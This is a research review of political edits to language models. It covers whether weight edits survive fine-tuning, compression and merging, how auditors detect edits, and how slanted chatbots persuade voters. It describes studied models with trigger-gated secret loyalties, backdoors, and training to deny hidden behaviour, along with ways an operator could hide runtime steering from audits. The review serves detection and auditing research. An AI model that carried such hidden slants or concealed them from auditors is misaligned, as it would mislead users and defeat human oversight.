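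Storing an edit in the weights therefore need not make it cruder than runtime steering. But none of the three traits was political, and a partisan lean may be harder to produce this way because the method can only strengthen or weaken what parts of the model already do. If neutrality training has left partisan features inactive in ordinary conversation, as Tam proposes, the method may have little to strengthen. Sun and colleagues also warn that people could use such edits to amplify biases and redistribute the models without clear provenance.

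### After further training

People often fine-tune a downloaded model without knowing or caring whether someone has edited it. Glass and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects edits stored in the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested two edits, one that removed the direction for refusing harmful requests and one that strengthened a direction for brevity.

They then trained the edited models in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to imitate answers from a general collection, about 0.1% of which were refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had the models write their own answers and rewarded those that a scoring model preferred. That model gave harmful answers low scores. The averages for the five models were:

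| | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning but only 2% under RLHF. The two used different data and settings, so the comparison doesn't show that RLHF generally preserves edits better. Supervised fine-tuning completely undid both the refusal edit and the brevity edit in SOLAR 10.7B, while the three Llama models kept 38–56% of the refusal edit and all of the brevity edit.

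Fine-tuning left the edits almost unchanged in the weights. It reversed an average of 0.4% of each edit's change along the steering direction, and at most 0.79%. The models had started refusing again through some other mechanism. Finding a political edit intact in a fine-tuned model's weights would therefore not show that the model was still slanted.

Glass and colleagues conclude that whether an edit survives further training depends on how strongly that training works against it. Refusals in the data directly opposed the refusal edit, whereas few examples worked against brevity. By the same reasoning, a partisan edit should survive training on computer code or medical records better than training on general conversations with balanced political answers. Even a small amount of opposing data can weaken an edit, since about one refusal per thousand examples restored much of the original behaviour.

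It is less clear which of the two edits a political one would resemble. Developers have trained the model to be neutral, just as they have trained it to refuse, so neutrality might return easily. But a partisan tone is also a style, like brevity, and most training data would not directly counteract it.

Traits that come from fine-tuning can also wear off. Herbster and colleagues cite earlier work in which further fine-tuning weakened safety training, even though the new data were harmless. That evidence is about trained refusals rather than political edits, but a political slant trained into a model might erode in the same way if later data work against it.

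A steering vector can remain useful after fine-tuning even if its stored effect has faded. Herbster and colleagues took an honesty vector from the original Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The copy's score on an honesty test rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with one method and to 74.6% with another. Someone with a partisan vector for a popular model might be able to reuse it on fine-tuned versions, though this result covers only honesty.

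### After compression or merging

Many people run compressed copies of open-weight models because these need less memory. The usual method, quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values (16 for a 4-bit model). A small edit can survive this rounding if it is spread over many weights. Suppose the permitted values are 0.01 apart and an edit adds 0.002 to every weight in a group. About four in five weights will round to the same value as before, and the rest will move up by 0.01. The average change is still about 0.002, though individual weights have larger errors.

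This argument assumes that the original weights lie evenly between the permitted values, and it does not account for how the rounding errors affect the text. Glass and colleagues warn that quantisation could damage an edit at least as much as fine-tuning does, but they did not test this. Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to ordinary models at three levels of precision, with and without political prompts. Their study can show whether compression shifts a model's existing lean, but not whether it preserves an implanted one.

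Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually versions of the same original. The simplest method averages them. If one version has the weights W + E, where E is a political edit, and the other has W + F, where F comes from unrelated fine-tuning, the average is:

½(W + E) + ½(W + F) = W + ½E + ½F

The merged model contains the edit at half strength, but its slant may not halve. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of weight changes and steering vectors in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, for traits such as power-seeking. As the strength rose, the model's preference for the target trait first grew roughly in proportion and then levelled off. Halving an edit might therefore remove about half its effect if the edit was weak, but little if it was strong. Text quality fell as the strength increased, so merging could make a slanted model more coherent. The changes in F could also oppose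 the slant or interact with it in ways this sum does not capture.

The evidence on fine-tuning comes from direct tests of refusal and brevity edits, while these expectations about compression and merging are based on arithmetic. None of these studies followed a political weight edit through ordinary downstream use. An experiment could do this by putting a left-leaning edit in one copy of a model and a right-leaning edit in another, then fine-tuning, compressing and merging each copy, with the same political tests repeated after every step. An unedited copy would have to go through the same steps, since those steps alone could shift a model's politics.

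## Can anyone tell that a model has been edited?

Detecting an edit, working out its purpose and identifying who made it are separate tasks, and each depends on what an observer can inspect. A chatbot's user sees only text, an auditor may have both the original and altered weights, and whoever runs the model can also read its activations. Some models can also generate reports that something has changed their activations, but these reports are unreliable.

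### Testing the text

An auditor who sees only text can ask the suspect model and the original the same political questions and compare the average scores. Suppose raters score each answer on a seven-point scale from left to right, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The number of answers the auditor needs from each model is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the smallest shift worth detecting. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a shift when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of catching a real one. A shift of 0.3 points therefore takes 2 × 7.85 × 2.25 / 0.09, or about 392 answers per model. A shift half that size takes four times as many.

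The answers have to be independent. Forty answers to each of ten questions aren't 400 independent answers, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. However often the auditor repeats the ten questions, the test measures a shift on those ten and gives little evidence about other subjects.

A general test can easily miss a slant that is confined to a few topics. If an edit moves answers by a full point on one topic in ten and leaves the rest alone, the average shift is 0.1, and the auditor needs about 3,500 answers per model to detect it. Testing only the affected topic takes about 36 answers per model, but the auditor has to guess which topic that is. The same arithmetic applies to a slant that appears only for certain users, but there the auditor has to pose as the right kind of user.

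Combining a model's answers into a party match can also hide a shift, as it did in the tests by Hollbeck and colleagues. Suppose a model agrees with party A on 28 of 40 questions and with party B on 18. If an edit moves four answers from A's position to B's, the totals become 24 and 22, and A is still the best match.

Even a clear difference in the text doesn't prove that anyone has edited the model, because a hidden system prompt can have the same effect. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, the prompt mattered far more than the choice of model. But the study also cites an audit that kept the persona constant and varied only the questionnaire's wording, where the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation. Auditors can therefore attribute a difference to the model if they control the whole prompt, but users of someone else's chatbot don't have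 that control.

### Searching for hidden loyalties

Auditors increasingly use AI agents to look for behaviour that nobody has thought to test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and further training had taught it not to admit the behaviour. An agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

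With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which had another model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. These figures are generous because one correct guess in ten counted as a success. Results depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviour. The best tool found over 80% of behaviours that models had learned from documents describing them, but it helped much less with those learned from example conversations, a more common way to train a chatbot.

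Text-only audits did far worse against a loyalty with a narrow trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to encourage harmful actions in support of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would favour that politician. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that didn't.

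None of five text-only techniques exposed the loyalty when auditors didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if they knew what kind of user triggered it. When they knew the politician, detection ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and the model. Each rate is based on 30 answers, so 17% is five answers. Auditors who knew both the politician and the trigger could provoke the behaviour more often, but false alarms became a problem. The smallest original model, which hadn't been trained to be loyal, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of automated audits.

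### Comparing the altered model with the original

The simplest comparison uses a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single bit almost certainly changes the code. If a download's checksum differs from the one the developer published, the two files differ, but the checksum doesn't show why. Compressing the model or fine-tuning it to write better French would also cause a mismatch. A match shows that the file is the one the developer published, but it doesn't show that the developer's model is neutral.

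An auditor can learn more by subtracting the original weights from the altered ones. If an ablation has been stored in the weights, the difference is −a·ddᵀW, and every column is a multiple of the direction d. A standard matrix decomposition can therefore recover d, and the auditor can steer the original model along it to see what it does. If a constant steering vector has been merged into a bias, subtraction gives αv directly. Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it changes the weights along many directions at once.

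Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, identified the 20 directions in which fine-tuning had most changed each of two weight matrices in every layer. They then flagged any input whose activations fell outside the normal range along any of these directions. They tested this on backdoored models, which drop their safety behaviour when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The method flagged 93–100% of inputs containing the trigger and under 1% of ordinary inputs.

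They also used these directions to survey released OLMo, Llama and Qwen chat models, and found signs of training on Chinese ideological content, mathematics and emoji. Those reflect the developers' own choices rather than tampering, but the same inspection could reveal a political edit. The alarm is probably less suited to finding one, because it responds to unusual inputs, and a lean that appeared in most political answers would become part of the normal range.

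Activations can reveal the purpose of an edit even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted the averages into lists of related words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks" and "options". When they added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations as steering vectors, the model wrote text resembling its training data.

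The researchers gave this evidence to an AI agent, which had to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. None had a partisan slant, though some had learned false facts on a subject labelled "Kansas abortion". The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for all but three models. An agent that could only chat with the models did much worse, even with 50 questions.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that rarely surface in conversation. They trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B to prefer owls or the soft drink Fanta, and chose those that showed the preference when asked about animals or drinks but almost never otherwise. Their method attaches a small trainable add-on to the original model and trains it to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models. The researchers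 say it copies the largest consistent difference, which is the bias, and leaves out the scattered changes that were masking it. With the add-on, the original model shows the preference in answers on unrelated subjects, where an auditing agent can find it.

| Task | Success from text alone | Success with the original model as well |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the broad aim of fine-tuning (Minder and colleagues) | 39% | 91% |
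| Find the preference for owls (Talaei and colleagues) | 37% | 70% |
| Find the preference for Fanta (Talaei and colleagues) | 33% | 100% |

These are large gains, but both methods have weaknesses that matter for political edits. The traces Minder and colleagues found faded when the training data were less uniform. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged above 2 on their five-point scale, where 2 means naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A slant taught as a small part of broader training could therefore be much harder to identify.

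Talaei and colleagues implanted their biases by training a model to behave as though it had a hidden prompt, and their add-on works at the same point in the model as a prompt does. They think this match helps explain the result, since other kinds of add-on detected the Fanta bias only 47% of the time. It is unclear how well the method would find a bias from ordinary fine-tuning. False alarms are also a risk if auditors run many sessions and treat a single positive result as proof of a bias. A tool that raised a false alarm in 5% of sessions would do so at least once in 30 sessions about 79% of the time. The researchers therefore report the share of sessions that found the bias.

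Reading a model's activations seems to help less when the original model isn't available for comparison. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, no tool that read or steered the altered model's activations matched the best text-based tool overall. Steering the model toward honesty reduced the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. The models in these tests had also been trained to resist audits, so the results aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

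### Testing how easily a model learns a slant

A model that already has a hidden tendency should need less training to show it openly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this into a test. They fine-tuned a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but updated only a small share of the trainable parameters. They then divided the resulting score for the behaviour by the score after updating all of them:

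R = score with some parameters trained / score with all parameters trained

A high R suggests that the behaviour was already in the model. Qwen3.6 35B, for instance, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, though only in response to unusual prompts. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for that behaviour and zero for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. An extensive search had found neither of those last two behaviours in the model.

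The test also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B. One had a hidden opposition to AI regulation. For that model, the researchers used 200 answers on a related theme, which dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment of advanced AI, and didn't need examples of the exact position. An auditor could similarly train a suspect model and its original on left-leaning and right-leaning answers and see whether the suspect learned one side more easily. The comparison with the original would be essential, since many unedited models already lean left on some tests.

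However, the auditor still has to guess the general subject. Kane and colleagues chose AuditBench models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

An auditor without the original model could compare the suspect model with one from a different developer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a tool that finds features on which two such models differ. It found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and another for American exceptionalism. Steering a model along the first feature made it write about the Communist Party even when asked about controversies in other countries, which suggests that the feature is not just for propaganda in general. But two developers' models can differ politically even if neither has been tampered with, so such a difference is weak evidence of an edit.

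### Reading a running system

A runtime edit leaves the weight file untouched, so comparing weight files can't reveal it. An auditor who downloads and tests the published file is testing the unedited model, so the checksum will match and the tests will show no sign of the edit.

Someone who can record the running system's activations can find the edit by running the same text, including any hidden prompt, through the published file and comparing the activations. Each layer depends only on the layers before it, so an edit at layer 18 leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Apart from small rounding differences between machines, the two sets of activations first differ at layer 18, where the difference is αv. This reveals the edit's location and vector. But the operator has to provide the recordings and could hide the edit by recording a run without it.

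Monitoring with a political probe takes less computation. If w is the probe's direction, adding αv changes its score by αv·w. Kim and colleagues propose using their word-by-word scores for monitoring, which could show where in a long answer a slant appears. The probe has to read the edited layer or a later one, because a probe on an earlier layer would detect the edit only indirectly, through the words the model had already written.

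A model can get a high score without writing slanted text. On Tam's partisan scale, Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets -0.086. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 0.169 on 84 prompts, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, yet it wrote balanced text on every political prompt. Zero separates the parties' tweets but evidently doesn't separate slanted answers from balanced ones. A monitor should compare the score with the unedited model's score on the same prompt rather than with zero.

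A real change in the score does not always come with slanted text, as Tam's single-feature pushes on the instruct model showed. But a large change is still good evidence of interference. Tam's push along the full partisan direction moved the score by 12, about 30 times the range of scores across the 84 prompts on the unedited model.

Steering can also change the text without changing the probe's score. If v is at right angles to w, then v·w is zero, so adding v does not change the score at that layer. A vector for one issue, such as immigration, could be nearly at right angles to a probe that learned the general difference between the parties. An operator who relies on a probe would therefore still need to test the model's text.

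### Can the model itself notice?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect a vector added to their own activations. Lindsey told the models that researchers might inject a "thought", added a vector for a word such as "dust", and asked whether they noticed anything. A correct report counted only if the model said it had noticed something before it mentioned the word, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

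Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released models reported a false positive in 100 trials without an injection. Weak vectors often went undetected, and strong ones made the model write about the concept instead of reporting it. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, including "justice" and "tradition", which is a hopeful sign for detecting political vectors, though Lindsey didn't test a partisan one. It did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, which someone using a steered chatbot would be unlikely to ask, two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

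Open-weight models have some of this ability too. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength, with no false alarms. Its base version reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so the ability appears to come from later training. Removing the refusal direction raised detection to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Adding a bias trained for this purpose improved detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

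Training a model specifically to report steering works better still. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open-weight models on examples with and without injected concepts, then tested them on 121 new concepts. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named the concept in 71.2%. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. No model reported an injection when there was none.

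The trained models were good at detecting vectors like those used in training, but not interference in general. Gemma 2 9B's detection rate was close to zero for weak vectors. It was 91% for vectors made with logistic regression, which pointed in much the same direction as the training vectors, but 1% for vectors made with another common method, which did not. Whether such a model would detect a partisan vector therefore depends on the vector's strength and the method used to make it.

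The training also lowered Gemma's score on a set of mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%, though a weaker version of the training preserved more of its ability. Noticing the steering did not help models resist it. After the training, all five models the researchers tested were easier to steer toward wrong answers to factual questions. Gemma, for example, gave the intended wrong answer 39.6% of the time, up from 14.1% before the training.

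These experiments concern vectors that software adds while the model runs. A constant vector merged into a bias produces the same activations, so you can't tell the two apart from the model's reports. For fine-tuned models, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an add-on that makes a model describe how its own weights have changed (*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*). They tested it on models that brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only after a secret code. The descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 for direct questioning and 1.38 for a set of 20 ordinary questions. However, an add-on trained on hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news that a model had learned, and vice versa, so a political version would need its own training examples.

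The add-on has a practical advantage because the auditor supplies it. Whoever holds the weights controls a model's built-in ability to report steering. They can remove that ability or train the model to deny being steered, much as Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess.

### Tracing the original model and the editor

If an operator doesn't disclose which model a chatbot uses, an auditor first has to find out which model to compare it with. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to do this from outputs alone. The test gives random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token. If the two agree significantly more often than the suspect agrees with any of several unrelated models, the test classes one as derived from the other. On more than 600 models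 with up to four billion parameters, 90–95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real links. The researchers assumed that nobody was trying to disguise a model's origin.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger statistical evidence, based on the order of a model's training data. Models tend to retain text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model would show the same pattern only by chance. The team checked over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models against the original training order. In all but six cases, the chance that an unrelated model would match so strongly was on the order of one in 100 million or less.

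That test needs the developer's record of the training order and the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to text. A related test works from published text, such as the posts of a suspicious social media account. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the developer repeats the end of the training run with the data reshuffled. Without that step, the test needs several hundred thousand tokens.

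These methods can trace an edited model to its parent, but they don't identify who edited it. In July 2025, Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, so knowing the parent leaves many possible editors. A vector or weight change doesn't include its maker's name. Identifying the editor takes evidence from outside the model, such as the account that uploaded the file or the logs of the server that ran it.

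## Do politically slanted models change people's minds?

No published trial appears to have tested whether a model with edited activations changes people's political views. Researchers have instead slanted their models with prompts or extra training. The closest study of edited models is *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), in which people talked with chatbots whose activations were steered toward everyday preferences, such as cost and cuisine. It examined whether the chatbots expressed those preferences, but not whether they changed anyone's views.

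The existing trials are still useful because readers see only the text. The same words should have the same effect whether they result from a prompt or an edit to the model. How well the trial results apply to an edited model therefore depends on how closely its text resembles what people read in the trials.

### Models told to argue and models left alone

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025; since revised) compared models told to argue a side with the same models given no side to argue. The researchers asked 1,523 people in the US about four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, they randomly assigned each participant to a three-minute conversation with a model or to no conversation, then asked whether the participant supported or opposed it. This produced 6,072 answers.

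The team had already given 43 models political survey questions and chose the ones that leaned furthest left or right on each topic. In some conversations, a hidden system prompt told the model to argue for its assigned side. In others, the prompt told the same models only to stay on topic and behave naturally. A separate model presented both sides. Participants did not know which version they were talking to.

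The main results are odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the probability that someone gives it divided by the probability that they don't. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, and a ratio of 1 means there is no difference. The baseline group in the table is people who had a balanced conversation or no conversation.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a conservative answer | 95% confidence interval |
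|---|---|---|
| Model told to argue the conservative side, against the baseline | 2.16 | 1.74–2.67 |
| Model told to argue the liberal side, against the baseline | 0.65 | 0.52–0.82 |
| Conservative-leaning model behaving naturally, against a liberal-leaning one | 0.98 | 0.82–1.17 |

An odds ratio of 2.16 would raise a person's chance of giving a conservative answer from 50% to 68%, and a ratio of 0.65 would lower it from 50% to 39%. The shift is smaller for people who already lean strongly, so a ratio of 2.16 would move someone at 90% only to 95%. On average, telling a model to argue a side added 10.6 percentage points to its effect.

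The models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect. The confidence interval rules out an odds ratio of 1.56, preregistered as the smallest effect worth caring about, but a smaller effect could exist.

One likely reason is that these models barely took sides in conversation. Only 50% of their conversations ended on the side they had favoured in the survey questions, compared with 60% when a prompt told them to argue for it. In a separate test, the team sent real users' political questions to five models and compared the answers with ChatGPT's original ones. A panel of other models classed between 64% and 81% of each model's answers as neutral. The trial shows that a model can lean to one side on survey questions without influencing users, but it provides little evidence about models whose lean does come through in conversation.

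### Are chatbots more persuasive than campaign advertising?

Aldahoul and colleagues report an average shift of 3.5 percentage points across all the slanted conversations, natural and instructed. They compare this with earlier studies in which political advertisements moved vote choice by between 0.7 and 2.3 points, and conclude that the models' effect is at least as large.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. As the team acknowledges, the advertising studies measured votes or opinions of candidates, while the trial measured views on policies. It is also unclear what the 3.5 points measure, because the paper describes them in one place as the difference from people who had no conversation, and in another as the gap between people who talked to conservative-leaning models and people who talked to liberal-leaning ones. If the second description is right, the effect of a single model would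 be only about half as large, which is within the range for advertisements.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives better evidence because it compares chatbots directly with an advocacy video. It reports two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, chatbots or a short advocacy video argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points relative to a non-political video, and the advocacy video raised it by 13.5. Chatbots arguing against a $15 minimum wage raised opposition by 13.6 points. The paper estimates an effect of 5.9 points for an advertisement on that issue, based on an earlier study's result adjusted to match the paper's sample.

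Chatbots did better than advertisements in the same kind of test. But the advertisements also moved policy views by 6 to 13 points, several times more than advertisements typically move votes. A 3.5-point shift in policy views would be small by comparison. The chatbots also had more time to persuade people. The video advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation took seven turns and included over 600 words from the chatbot.

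The second experiment used newer models, each arguing against the participant's existing view. Relative to a placebo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of people to its side on average, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The models had larger effects when arguing for the liberal position than for the conservative one. However, the people who heard liberal arguments started with different views from those who heard conservative ones, so the gap may reflect the people rather than the models. Chen and colleagues asked for opinions straight after the conversation and did not follow up.

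### Which of these does an edited model resemble?

A strongly edited model is probably more like the models told to argue. Many of the steered completions that Tam printed took a clear position, such as calling Medicare for All a nightmare for taxpayers. A weak edit that changes only the tone or the choice of examples may be closer to the natural condition, and its effect could be too small for a trial of this size to detect.

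Unlike a persuasion prompt, even a strong edit does not tell the model to change the user's mind, so the model may state a view without answering objections to it. Edits also sometimes produce contradictions or push an answer in the wrong direction. The effects of models told to argue are therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on the effect of an edit alone than as an estimate of it. However, an operator could also prompt an edited model to persuade.

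A trial could settle this by randomly assigning people to talk with an edited model, the same model with a partisan prompt, or the same model unaltered. The edited and prompted models would each need a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, and the trial would have to measure how slanted the conversations were. Without that measurement, a null result could mean either that slanted text did not persuade people or that the edit did not make the text slanted.

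### Slant that users don't know about

In the trial by Aldahoul and colleagues, people did not know that the model might be arguing for one side. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) also hid the slant in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 299 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral assistant. All three assistants were GPT-3.5 Turbo with different hidden instructions.

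The first task was to form an opinion on little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. Most people used the assistant like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the topic was. The conservative assistant moved Democrats toward the conservative position both on topics that conservatives usually support and on topics that liberals usually support. The liberal assistant moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left on the conservative topics. On the liberal topics, it had no more effect than the neutral assistant, which also shifted people to the left.

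In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget between four services. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the assistant and then revised it. The largest changes came from people whose assistant disagreed with their party:

| Average change in share of budget (percentage points) | Democrats with the conservative assistant | Republicans with the liberal assistant |
|---|---|---|
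| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

These figures are changes from each person's first allocation, not differences from the neutral group, and the last is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The pattern is still consistent, and the task resembles ordinary use of an assistant more than a debate does. In all, 48% of participants asked the assistant for its opinion. People may be easier to influence on an unfamiliar budget than on abortion or immigration, where they already have firm views.

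Participants who noticed the bias changed their views about as much as those who did not. This finding is only a correlation, because Fisher and colleagues could not control who noticed. Some people may have noticed the bias because the assistant had pushed them harder.

Experiments that control what people are told about a chatbot show that this information can make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they had been led to see it as politically biased. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect. That study used 60 British policy positions on which AI had been unusually persuasive in earlier research, including 27 associated with the Conservatives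 and 23 with Labour. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation also reduced persuasion.

A label that only hints at an ulterior motive may not make a chatbot less persuasive. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 US adults debate GPT-4o, introduced as either an American or a Chinese chatbot. People initially trusted the "Chinese" chatbot's intentions less, but it changed their attitudes just as much.

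When someone hides an edit, users get no such warning. Trials of open persuasion might therefore understate how persuasive the same text could be when people take it for neutral information. No trial of an edited model has compared the two conditions.

### Small open-weight models trained to persuade

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), includes Llama 3.1 8B, the model edited in most of the political steering studies. Its 76,977 British participants each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their average with that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

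When told to persuade, Llama 3.1 8B shifted opinions by about 6 points. The team then tried two ways to make it more persuasive. First, they fine-tuned it on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. Second, they left its weights unchanged and had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn, then sent the one that a separate reward model predicted would change the person's mind most.

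Selecting replies raised the small model's effect to about 9 points, which matched or beat the effect of the GPT-4o version that OpenAI released in August 2024. Fine-tuning made no clear difference. Averaged over Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters, selection added 2.3 points and fine-tuning added 0.3.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. This is partly right, since the small open model was already fairly persuasive before a reward model was used to select its replies. But changing the open model's weights didn't help, and the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which the team had trained through OpenAI's paid service on 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion. Someone copying the selection method would need similar data and a capable model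 to score the replies.

An edit that pushes every user the same way may persuade almost as well as one that tailors its arguments to each user. In this study, giving models information about the user, such as age, party and initial opinion, increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Models in the British study were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. Prompting them to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. The facts-and-evidence prompt also made some models less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims from GPT-4o's March 2025 version were accurate with that prompt, compared with 78% with the others. Selecting the most persuasive replies lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 points.

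A system combining the most persuasive options would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

False claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, not the reason the models persuade people. When the team told the 405-billion-parameter Llama to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, said, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

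If that is right, invented quotations in steered text could persuade because they look like evidence, though true quotations would work as well. But the role of facts may depend on the model. Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the same prompt, which made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points.

### Posts compared with conversations

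Someone with a slanted model could publish its text instead of running a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Those figures imply that the message alone shifted opinions by about 7 points. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which written messages also changed attitudes, including on polarised issues such as an assault weapons ban.

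By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British study was much larger, so it was better able to detect a difference of a few points. Static text also persuaded people in these tests, so a slanted model could influence people who never talk to it.

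### Effects on voters

Views on candidates seem harder to move than views on policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The effect was larger for people who opposed the candidate. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, about four times the average effect of advertisements in the previous two presidential elections (AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*).

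Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. For each candidate, the table shows the difference in support between people who talked to a chatbot on that candidate's side and people who talked to one on the other side. The results for Canada and Poland are for the standard version of the chatbot.

| Election | Candidate further left | Candidate further right |
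|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Harris: 3.1 points | Trump: 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney: 8.4 points | Poilievre: 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski: 9.5 points | Nawrocki: 6.3 points |

Because the two chatbots argued for opposite sides, each accounts for only part of the gap. In the US, support for Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with the pro-Harris model, and support for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump model. The effects there were smaller, possibly because voters already knew both candidates well.

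The US chatbots also made supporters of the candidate they promoted more likely to say they would vote, by 2.4 points for Harris supporters and 2.6 for Trump supporters. They did not significantly change how likely the other candidate's supporters were to vote. In Canada, the chatbots had no reliable effect on turnout in either group.

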